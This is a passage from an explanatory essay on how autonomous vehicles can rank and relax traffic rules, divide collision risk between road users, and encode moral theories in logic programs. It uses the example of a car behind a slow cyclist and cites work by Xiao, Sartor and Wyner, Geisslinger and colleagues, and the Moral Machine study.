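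The values of two minutes and one centimetre per second are judgements about how much law-breaking a given inconvenience excuses. The theorems about rulebooks hold whatever values are chosen.

### Relaxing the rules in order

A ranking is useful only if the car can find the trajectory at the top of it. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, describe a method for this. They require every pair of rules to have either a priority or equal rank, which removes the gaps. The method then works roughly like this:

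1. Look for a trajectory that satisfies every rule.
2. If there isn't one, relax the lowest-priority group of rules and look again, while keeping the violations small.
3. If that fails, enforce the lowest group again and relax the next one up. If that fails too, relax both.
4. Continue upwards through the combinations and stop at the first that works.

The physical limits on braking and steering always stay in force.

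No trajectory satisfies the clearance, line and progress rules together. When clearance ranks first, the line second and progress last, the method relaxes progress first. Waiting then satisfies the other two rules, so the search ends without testing trajectories that cross the line. When progress ranks above the line, the method relaxes the line rule first. The car then crosses the line, but by about 40 centimetres rather than a whole lane, because the method also penalises the size of the violation.

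The number of combinations doubles with each additional priority group. Three groups give 8 and twelve give 4,096, although the search usually doesn't have to try them all. Xiao and colleagues report that a single optimisation step usually takes less than a hundredth of a second, but one trajectory requires many steps.

Rules of equal rank also need a common scale. In one example, lane keeping and the speed limit have the same priority, and a trajectory whose worst score on these rules is 0.35 beats one whose worst score is 0.4. Whoever converts metres and kilometres per hour into those scores decides how much speeding is as bad as a given amount of drifting out of lane.

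The method can also grade a drive afterwards. A trajectory passes if the method can't find a better one, though a better one might still exist. A car that crossed the line by 40 centimetres to overtake the cyclist would pass under one ordering of the rules and fail under the other, while a car that crossed by 45 centimetres would fail under both. Xiao and colleagues recognise that failing cars for such small differences could make the failure rate undesirably high, and suggest an intermediate grade that would trigger further investigation.

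### Letting a vehicle give a reason

In a rulebook, the reasons for breaking a rule are implicit in the priorities. Alternatively, the car could state its reason and someone else could judge it afterwards. Sartor and Wyner (2025) propose such a system, based on the British Highway Code, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*.

They write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog. Their two main examples are rules 170 and 171. Under rule 170, a driver turning into a road *should* give way to pedestrians crossing it. Under rule 171, a driver at a junction with both a stop sign and a solid white line *must* stop before crossing the line. Breaking a "must" rule is an offence. A "should" rule isn't binding by itself, but a court may consider a breach of it.

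The framework has three kinds of agent:

- The **vehicle** has beliefs about its surroundings, an intended action and a justification, which is a broader goal such as getting a patient to hospital. A learned component proposes the action, and the logic checks whether the rules permit it.
- A **violation detector**, such as a speed camera, records what the vehicle did but knows nothing about why.
- The **validator** has a role like that of a police officer or judge. It receives the violation from the detector, and the circumstances and the reasoning trace from the vehicle. It then decides whether to impose a penalty.

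This division of labour is attractive because a validator with the trace might be used to distinguish a joyrider from a driver with a dying passenger, which a camera can't do. The outcome depends largely on which justifications the rules accept.

Sartor and Wyner print a version of rule 171 with exceptions. In the notation used earlier, with V for the vehicle and J for its justification, it amounts to this:

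```
must_stop(V) :- at_junction(V), sees_stop_sign(V),
                sees_solid_line(V), not exception(V).
exception(V) :- emergency_vehicle(V).
exception(V) :- has_justification(V, J).
```

The last line places no condition on J. Suppose a car's justification is that its passenger is bleeding to death, or only that its passenger wants to be home for the start of a football match. Either fact matches the last line, so the program derives `exception`. Then `not exception` fails, and the program no longer derives an obligation to stop.

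Another printed rule determines when a vehicle may break an obligation. Vehicles have penalty points to spend, which the code calls tokens. Leaving out the lines that update the vehicle's state, the rule says:

```
can_break_rule(V, R) :- must(V, R), penalty(R, P),
                        tokens(V, T), T >= P.
```

A vehicle may break a rule R if it has at least as many tokens T as the penalty P. The full version then deducts the penalty and lowers the vehicle's willingness to take risks. For instance, a vehicle with 12 tokens and a risk level of 0.8 could break a three-point rule four times. Its risk level would fall to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally zero. (The printed code needs a small repair before it can do this, because the line that looks up the current risk level is commented out.)

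With that repair, both rules run correctly, but neither tests whether the reason is good. Under the second rule, a car with 12 tokens may skip the stop line to save its passenger a few seconds, but a car with two tokens and a dying passenger may not. If one program contained both rules, a car with any justification would also keep its tokens, because the exception would cancel the obligation and leave no `must` to break.

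Sartor and Wyner call their implementation a proof of concept and say they have not yet formally defined the relation between a vehicle's justification and its intention. They also describe a safety check that is not in the two rules. If the vehicle perceives another road user it might hit, it follows the rules that prevent the collision. This would exclude the worst cases, provided that the vehicle perceives everyone. The validator may not reject a frivolous reason later, because in the framework it has the same rules as the vehicle. If those rules include the exception as printed, the validator will also accept any reason.

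Sartor and Wyner left the slot J open because nobody can list every abnormal situation in advance. Replacing J with a list of acceptable reasons, such as a medical emergency, would keep out the bad reasons that the open slot allows, but it would also exclude good reasons that nobody foresaw. A condition such as "the reason is serious enough" would avoid both problems if a program could evaluate it, but its vagueness creates other difficulties.

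### What the law says about its own conflicts

Legal systems have long dealt with conflicting rules, and some of their solutions are easy to encode. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, finds many explicit priorities in Dutch traffic law. Traffic signs override general traffic rules, and temporary signs override permanent ones. On right of way, traffic lights override signs. A police officer's instructions override both signs and rules. If several speed limits apply, the lowest counts.

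General principles also resolve some conflicts. A specific rule overrides a general one. For example, a driver at a junction normally gives way to traffic from the right, but a driver on a paved road doesn't have to give way to one emerging from an unpaved road. A statute also overrides a lower regulation. Lawyers and logicians call rules that can be overridden like this defeasible. They are defaults with exceptions, like the ASP rules that use `not`.

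Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, is much harder to encode. Because it is in a statute, Prakken treats it as an implicit exception to all the detailed rules in lower-ranking regulations. It takes priority if following a detailed rule would endanger or impede traffic.

Driving too slowly can be a legal problem. Prakken mentions a Google car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. Prakken thinks this behaviour would have violated Article 5 in the Netherlands. A car that crawls behind a cyclist while 20 vehicles queue might raise a similar question. But crossing the line to pass the cyclist could cause danger, which the same article also forbids, so a programmer would still have to decide which part of the article applies.

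Prakken goes further and argues that the behaviour of autonomous systems should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed". The law is one factor among several, and social convention or common sense sometimes outweighs it. In one of his examples, which is close to the case of the cyclist, a driver passes a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nobody is coming the other way. Prakken considers this illegal but socially acceptable.

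D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, are much less willing to let a car depart from the law. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, worked on the principles with collaborators at Ford. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* reports that Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law, and that the project grew out of asking whether the policy applies to automated driving. The answer consists of three rules in order of priority:

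1. Maintain the duty of care to all road users.
2. Actively avoid harm.
3. Follow the traffic code.

The traffic code has the lowest priority, so the car may leave its lane to avoid hitting someone, as long as it keeps its duty of care to everyone else. D'Amato and colleagues argue that this breaks the traffic code but not the law as a whole, because American courts recognise a defence of necessity. In one case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Outside cases of necessity, D'Amato and colleagues see no clear legal defence for violating an unambiguous provision.

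Convenience is not among the three rules. A slow cyclist isn't an emergency, so a car that followed the rules would presumably wait, unless the traffic code itself contained an exception. It also wouldn't make the close pass if 1.1 metres fell short of the duty of care.

Their main argument for such strictness is that if cars follow the traffic code exactly, a change in the code changes how the cars drive, which gives lawmakers more influence than they have over human drivers. This argument seems strong. A police officer can let it go when one driver crosses a line to pass a cyclist, but a company that programs thousands of cars to do so has in effect amended the rule for its fleet. Prakken's position is more plausible as a description of how people drive than as grounds for letting a manufacturer program cars to drive the same way.

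D'Amato and colleagues also say that the remaining task is to translate the principles into engineering requirements, without endless philosophical debate. That is too optimistic. The laws they discuss require a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, which a programmer must turn into a number. Choosing between 1.1 and 1.5 metres of clearance beside a cyclist involves the same kind of judgement.

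### Enforcing ethical rules while the system runs

The order of exceptions also matters when software enforces rules during operation. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, work with rules that are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural, which they abbreviate to SLEEC. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions. Where several exceptions are true, the last one on the list takes priority. A rule for the cyclist might look like this:

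```
IF     there is a solid centre line       THEN stay in lane
UNLESS a slow cyclist is ahead            IN WHICH CASE cross and pass
UNLESS an oncoming vehicle is in sight    IN WHICH CASE stay behind
```

With a cyclist ahead and a lorry approaching, both exceptions apply. The last one takes priority, so the car stays behind the cyclist. If someone swapped the last two lines, the car would cross into the lorry's path even though the enforcement software was working as designed.

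The software runs alongside the system it controls, monitoring the situation and evaluating a formal model of the rules. Unlike a monitor that only reports violations, it intervenes if the system is about to break a rule. It resembles the rule layers that check a learned planner's paths. Engineers can add or remove rules without rewriting the system's main program.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the approach on a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules and refined them with feedback from outside experts. In simulation and on a real robot, the software made the robot follow the rules and added negligible delay. A car would be a harder test because it has to react in fractions of a second, while one of the robot's rules involves waiting for a minute.

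That rule also shows how hard it is to get a list of exceptions right. By default, when a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on a screen how they are. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

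De Sanctis and colleagues say the robot checks for physical problems only after it has given encouragement, to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily. A patient who strains a muscle early on might therefore be encouraged to continue before anyone calls the nurse. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty and say that the robot's main program should handle severe problems instead. The enforcer can guarantee that the robot follows the nine rules, but a patient's safety would also depend on a program that the rules don't describe.

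### What experts think the car should do

None of these methods specifies where the priorities should come from. One possible source is experts in the field. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They first asked what should influence how a car plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and respect for local customs.

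They then showed the experts a video similar to the cyclist case. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road has solid double yellow lines, and the opposite lane is empty for the moment.

Only one expert, the only one with a legal background, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake. They argued that staying behind would disrupt traffic, frustrate passengers and other drivers, and make the cyclist uncomfortable with a car following so closely. Others expected a human driver to take control and overtake, which isn't possible in a car without a driver.

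This result is suggestive, but it doesn't mean that 17 experts favoured crossing the line. The researchers asked what the road users *would* do and why, and some experts volunteered a view about what the car *should* do. The sample is also small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts and referrals.

Experts on both sides appealed to safety. One expected the car to follow the cyclist because overtaking is risky, while another wanted it to overtake because holding up traffic also creates risks. One expert thought that a car should stop at a red light even when there is no danger, as a sign of respect for shared norms, but that failing to pass the cyclist when the opposite lane was empty would look "stupid". A rulebook with a single rank for "obey traffic law" couldn't reproduce both of these judgements, because it would need to rank each kind of traffic rule separately.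 Another expert said that drivers in the UK may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. A car there whose rules included this exception would have no conflict to resolve when the cyclist was that slow.

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Cars should always put safety first. When strict legality conflicts with legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, they should prefer the pragmatic action, provided that safety is fully maintained. They should obey the law by default and depart from it only in carefully limited ways when it conflicts with more important values.

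In the cyclist case, the second guideline seems to favour crossing into the oncoming lane, but safety is hardly ever "fully maintained" when a car does this. One of the experts observed that a car required to avoid all risk might never move. A programmer therefore can't use the guidelines without a threshold for acceptable risk.

### Scoring trajectories by human reasons

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a related study, quantifies such reasons. It simulates a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The case is based on a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist where overtaking was illegal.

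They compared four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. Three people have a stake in the choice. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. Each trajectory T gets a score F between 0 and 1 for each person, averaged over the length of the manoeuvre. The total is

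S(T) = B(w) × (w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)),

where the weights w say how much each person counts, and B(w) is a balance factor that shrinks as the weights become more unequal.

With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. A rulebook with clearance at the top would reject the small-gap overtake first. More weight on the driver favours the small gap, a heavy weight on the cyclist favours the large gap, and a heavy weight on the policymaker favours staying behind. When the top two options score almost the same, a small change in the weights can switch the choice. Suryana and colleagues emphasise this sensitivity and say their framework doesn't prescribe the right weights.

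The balance factor is meant to prevent anyone from being ignored, but it depends on the weights and not on the trajectory, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. If someone's weight is exactly zero, every trajectory scores zero and they all tie. If the weight is one in a thousand, the ranking is almost the same as it would be if that person were left out.

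The scoring functions also reflect a choice to use the same constant, 0.2, for each metre the car is too close and each second it follows for too long. Once the car is inside the cyclist's preferred distance, moving another 40 centimetres closer lowers the cyclist's safety score at that moment by only about 8%. Following for ten seconds beyond the cyclist's patience lowers the comfort score by about 86%, and the driver's score falls just as steeply with time. The cyclist's score therefore counts having a car one metre closer as no worse than having it behind for one more second, which probably helps explain why the small gap scored so well. Few cyclists would accept that trade-off, and changing the weights between the three people would not correct it.

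## How risk is divided between road users

A car that passes a cyclist at 1.1 metres instead of 1.5 will almost always pass safely, but a collision is slightly more likely, and the cyclist would suffer most of the injury. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. Every position in the lane, including the middle, divides the risk between road users in some way. Moving towards the truck puts more of the risk on the car's passengers, because a truck is much heavier than a car, while moving towards the cyclist puts more of it on the cyclist.

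Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour passengers. In six online studies, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but would rather ride in cars that protected passengers. A Google patent from 2014 described how a car might position itself in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk. The European Union has countered a similar shift of risk before by banning bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because they endanger pedestrians and cyclists. Regulating where a program places a car in its lane is much harder.

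The branch of philosophy that deals with such choices is the ethics of risk, which asks what risks people may impose on one another when nobody knows the outcome. A person's risk R is usually defined as an expected harm:

R = p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + …

Each p is the probability of one possible collision, and each H is the harm this person would suffer in it, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst. If a cyclist has a 12 in 100,000 chance of a collision that would cause a harm of 0.5, the cyclist's risk is 6 in 100,000.

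### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist on one side with a truck on the other. Hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.5 and the car's passenger almost none. Hitting the truck would cause the passenger a harm of 0.2 and the truck driver almost none. The car can keep closer to the cyclist (option 1) or closer to the truck (option 2). All the figures below are in units of 1 in 100,000:

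| | Chance of hitting cyclist | Chance of hitting truck | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Option 2 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Option 1 is best for minimising total risk. Option 2 is best for protecting the person at greatest risk, because it lowers the highest individual risk from 6 to 4. It is also best for equal treatment, because both people face the same risk.

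Either answer can be defended. In a million such passes, option 1 would cause 70 units of harm and option 2 would cause 80. Someone who cycles as often as they ride in the car would face a lower average risk under option 1, 3.5 instead of 4. But many cyclists never ride in such a car. They don't benefit from the passenger's trip, and option 1 gives them six times the passenger's risk.

Designers can prove that a planner is optimal under whichever rule they choose. If the planner adds up the risks for each candidate path and picks the smallest total, they can prove that no candidate has a smaller total. If it instead picks the path whose highest individual risk is smallest, they can prove that no candidate has a smaller maximum. Both proofs are sound, but one car keeps closer to the cyclist and the other to the truck, and a regulator would still have to decide which car to allow.

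### A planner that combines several principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that doesn't rely on a single rule. It works as follows:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and estimates each road user's risk on each of them.
2. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity. It uses a candidate that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if no better one is available.
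3. It calculates a cost for every candidate in the highest available level.
4. It carries out the candidate with the lowest cost, and plans again at the next time step.

The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm comes from a formula fitted to American crash records, which uses the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is protected by a vehicle. Mass has a large effect. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s under the formula. The formula excludes age and gender by design.

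For valid candidates, the cost combines risk, comfort and progress. If there are none, only risk counts. The risk part is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where the weights w say how much each principle counts, and:

- J_B is the average risk of all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that the designers choose.
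- J_R is a discount for responsibility, which makes the risk to someone count for less if, for example, they are breaking traffic rules.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine the principles because each can give bad results on its own. Minimising the average risk can leave one person with a very high risk. Their 2021 paper shows that minimising differences in risk would favour two certain deaths over leaving one person unharmed and the other with a 1% chance of a trivial injury. Minimising the greatest possible harm would favour inflicting a harm of 0.99 on any number of people over a 1% chance of inflicting a harm of 1 on one person.

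### What the weights do

In the example of the cyclist and the truck, option 1 has an average risk of 3.5 and a difference in risk of 5, while option 2 has an average of 4 and a difference of 0. The greatest possible harm is 0.5 in both cases, so J_M is the same for both options. This term protects the person who could suffer the worst injury, who isn't always the person with the highest risk. With equal weights, option 2 has the lower cost, at 4 compared with 8.5 before J_M is added. Option 1 has the lower cost only if the weight on equality is less than a tenth of the weight on the average.

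Equal weights can also lead the planner to prefer an option that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose a third option leaves the cyclist's risk at 6 and raises the passenger's from 1 to 6. The average rises from 3.5 to 6, but the difference falls from 5 to 0, so the cost is 6 instead of 8.5. On risk alone, the planner would rank this option above option 1. Few people would want this result, which philosophers call levelling down.

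With n road users, raising the lowest risk by one unit adds w_B/n to the cost through the average and subtracts 2w_E/n through the differences. Leaving responsibility aside, the cost can therefore never fall merely because somebody's risk has risen if w_B is at least twice w_E. This is a moral property that one can state precisely and prove. The equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their simulations don't meet the condition.

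The responsibility discount raises a similar problem. The printed formula for J_B divides by the number of road users, but the one for J_R doesn't. With four road users, a pedestrian's risk has a weight of one quarter in J_B, and a responsibility of 0.5 subtracts one half. The net weight is minus one quarter, so these two terms would reward the planner for putting that pedestrian in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this, so the printed formula is probably missing a division. But a verifier that checked software against the printed formula would pass software containing the error.

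Even with the right formula, someone has to decide how responsible a person is. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs morally from one who is running for their life, but the car may be unable to tell them apart.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Since most of the risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

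Planners that took risk into account reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner substantially reduced the risk to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks because a collision harms them more.

The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to inaccuracies in their risk model and partly to the small number of crashes. The clearest result is therefore a reduction in risk as estimated by the planner itself. Geisslinger and colleagues also left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They used equal weights only as an example and want society to agree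 on the real ones.

### Later planners

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised this approach in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports their objection that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could directly oppose one another. The two ways past the cyclist are a simple example of such opposition, and the weights determine the choice between them without a reason for it.

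Tolksdorf and colleagues instead object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in. The planner may rate the move as safe because the automated car's sensors have tracked the slower car throughout, but the other driver hasn't seen the automated car coming and can't predict what it will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate the risk of each possible collision twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with the other road user's uncertainty about the car.

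The test used 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with a planner that accounted only for the car's own risk, one that also accounted for the risk to others raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that accounted only for the risk to others did worst overall, because it put the car at significant risk without consistently making the others much safer.

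The planner that considered both sides took a narrow gap when the merging car was predictable to the drivers around it, and slowed down and used a larger gap when the car was less predictable. This seems sensible, but Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and a real car would have to estimate it. Their method also minimises the sum of the two sides with no term for equality, so one road user could still end up with much more risk than the rest.

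Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, built Geisslinger and colleagues' first three terms into the training of a learned planner. The training rewards progress and comfort while trying to keep the expected risk cost below a limit. They tested the planner on 75 recorded scenarios that it had not seen in training. With the strictest limit, the average risk scores were:

| What the training considered | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
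|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| The car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The selfish version achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in risk to others. This makes sense because a car that avoids collisions for its own sake also avoids hitting other people. The remaining difference, between 0.099 and 0.071, is small compared with the spread across scenarios, which was about 0.07 for both versions. The ethical version behaved noticeably better in one scenario, where it stayed behind a cyclist on a road with dense oncoming traffic while the planner without a risk cost tried to squeeze past.

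During training, this method aims to keep average risk within a limit. This doesn't guarantee anything about a particular drive, and the trained network has no written rules to verify instead.

### Asking the public

If a proof can't choose the weights, one might ask the people who will share the road with the cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) did this through a website where visitors saw a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and chose which group it should spare. Millions of people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. The researchers reasoned that even a solution ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars.

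Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of high social status and pedestrians who were obeying the law. The countries fell into three broad groups, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group.

It would be a mistake to turn these answers directly into policy, partly because the main survey made people choose a side. A much smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let participants ask the car to treat both sides equally. Hölzer (2025), *Enter Technico*, a review of a book on crash dilemmas, reports that with this option the share of participants who wanted to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat people of all ages equally. Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are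 we?* summarises Bigman and Gray's conclusion that the apparent preference for unequal treatment may be an artefact of the forced-choice format.

It is less clear whether people still preferred to save the larger group. The book under review, by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, reports that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save as many lives as possible and 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and suspects that the two figures are swapped. This matters because the book presents the preference for saving the larger group as perhaps its most important finding.

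The wording of the option may be part of the problem. If five people are on one side and one is on the other, "treat them equally" could mean tossing a coin or counting every life once, which favours saving the five. Paulo, Bigman and colleagues argue that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways and propose asking about impartiality instead.

Even a perfectly worded survey would show only what people think, and they may be wrong. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, transport researcher Noah Goodall said that the answers included unethical choices, such as putting dogs ahead of criminals. Hölzer adds that current cars can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. Much of the survey therefore concerns distinctions that current cars can't reliably make.

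It is still worth asking the public about choices that cars actually face. A more useful question would be how much extra risk a passenger should accept to make a cyclist safer, with probabilities close to those on real roads.

### The German rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing down what an automated car may do when harm is unavoidable. In 2017 a government ethics commission published 20 guidelines. Under these guidelines, according to a 2021 paper by Geisslinger and colleagues, a country should license automated cars only if they cause less harm overall than human drivers. A car must not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, and people's age must not affect its decision.

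In the commission's view, programming cars to minimise the number of victims does not violate human dignity if the program works with probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims would be. This separates a general policy, which lowers everyone's risk in advance, from a decision to kill a particular person. The distinction is clear when engineers write the software, but less clear half a second before a crash, when the car has detected a specific cyclist and still has only probabilities to work with.

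A German statute of 2021 turned part of this into law. In the unofficial translation that Hölzer uses, a car's accident-avoidance system must meet three requirements:

1. It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it considers their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it can't avoid a risk to human life either way, it does not weigh people by personal characteristics.

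The last requirement is unusually suitable for a formal guarantee. One could write it as "if two scenes differ only in people's personal characteristics, the car chooses the same trajectory." A rule-based program whose facts don't include age or gender satisfies this automatically, at least in its decisions.

The guarantee would not cover perception. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, and that a vision system's training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A car could provably ignore age when choosing a path and still hit children more often. Adding age to a harm formula would probably improve its predictions, since older people are more fragile, but the car would then be weighing people by age.

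The statute doesn't settle which of the two ways past the cyclist the car should take. Neither option uses a personal characteristic or involves unavoidable harm. The statute as Hölzer describes it has no rule for dividing everyday risk, so its duty to reduce harm doesn't necessarily favour the option with the lower total risk.

### Whether crash dilemmas matter for design

The Moral Machine's questions are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such cases should influence the design of cars.

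Johannes Himmelreich argues that solutions to trolley cases are of limited help in novel and uncertain situations, and that ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, deserve more attention. Julian De Freitas and colleagues consider trolley dilemmas too contrived to inform engineering or policy. A real car has a continuous range of possible paths instead of two, and its software cannot predict with certainty who will die on any of them.

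There is also a physical reason to brake rather than swerve. Tyres that are steering have less grip left for braking, so braking in a straight line is often safer. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral student, concludes that braking should be the default. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for everyone, doesn't cause another collision on the car's path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

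The philosopher Geoff Keeling defends the relevance of trolley cases. Paulo and Kirchmair compare these cases to laboratory experiments because they remove realistic detail to isolate one moral question. The objection that such dilemmas are rare is weaker for a large fleet than for a single driver. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. If automated cars drove all of those miles and met a true dilemma once every 10 billion miles, they would still face about 300 a year.

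Keeling used imaginary crashes to show that a proposed algorithm, which always protected the person with the worst prospects, gave that person's claims too much weight. This flaw would also have affected ordinary driving, where it would have been much harder to spot. Geisslinger and colleagues treated Keeling's cases as challenges for their planner, and the cases are one reason it combines several principles.

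Such tests can also catch arithmetic errors. In their 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues apply their principles to the trolley problem, with a car in place of the trolley. Minimising total risk favours killing one person instead of five. They report that the equality principle gives a tie, with a score of 5 for each option. But this calculation omits the car's occupants, who face no risk but are included in the paper's definitions. With one occupant, killing one person scores 6 and killing five scores 10, so the equality principle also favours killing one.

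Trolley cases therefore seem valuable for testing a rule before anyone installs it, much as Dennis and Fisher tested their smart home with a fire. They are a poor guide to how a car should use its computing power, since slowing down early prevents more harm than choosing well at the last moment. But the critics' preferred alternative still raises the moral question. If a car brakes hard for a pedestrian when a motorcycle is close behind it, it lowers the pedestrian's risk and raises the motorcyclist's.

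## Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

A rule for dividing risk ends up in a car because somebody chose it, and so does a ranking of traffic rules. The claim that such a car is "provably ethical" treats that choice as already justified. Set out as an argument, the claim is:

1. The rules are ethical.
2. The system provably follows the rules.
3. Therefore, the system is provably ethical.

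Even if the second premise is true and the sensors and brakes never fail, the word "provably" applies only to that premise. If someone is 80% sure that the rules are ethical, a proof that the car follows them doesn't make them any surer of it, so the argument can't give them more than 80% confidence in its conclusion. Kothawade and colleagues write that because AUTO-DISCERN's decisions rest on human-style reasoning, "their ethics can be ensured". A proof can ensure that the decisions follow from the rules, but whether the rules are ethical has to be shown some other way, and some philosophers argue that no set of written rules could capture what ethics requires.

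### One trolley, three moralities

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) presents a program for the trolley problem, written in answer set programming (ASP), that keeps its ethics separate from its description of the world. This separation makes the gap between the premises easy to see.

The lower layer describes a runaway train without using any moral terms. Five people are on the main track, one is on a side track and one is on a bridge. The program must choose exactly one of two actions. It can switch the train to the side track, which kills the person there, or push the person off the bridge, which kills that person but stops the train. Either action saves the five.

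The upper layer contains the doctrine of double effect, which also governed Dennis and Fisher's smart home. It permits an action with good and bad effects under four conditions:

- The action itself is good or neutral.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

Berreby and colleagues count an event as bad if it violates someone's right. They also treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it, which merges the second and third conditions. One of the resulting rules, slightly simplified, is:

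```
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A, E1), bad(E1),
                    prevents(E1, E2), bad(E2).
```

An action is impermissible if it causes a bad event that prevents another bad event. Pushing causes a fatal collision on the main track, and that collision keeps the train from reaching the five, so the rule forbids pushing. Switching also causes a death, but the five are safe as soon as the train leaves the main track, whether or not anyone is on the side track. The program therefore has one stable model, in which the agent switches the train. If the five are on the side track and the one is on the main track, switching becomes impermissible because it would kill more people than it saved.

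To make the program follow a different theory, one would change only the upper layer. One alternative forbids an action only if it causes more deaths than it prevents. Another forbids any action that causes a death. With the original numbers, the verdicts would be:

| Upper layer | Switch | Push | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | 1 |
| Fewest deaths | Permitted | Permitted | 2 |
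| Never cause a death | Forbidden | Forbidden | 0 |

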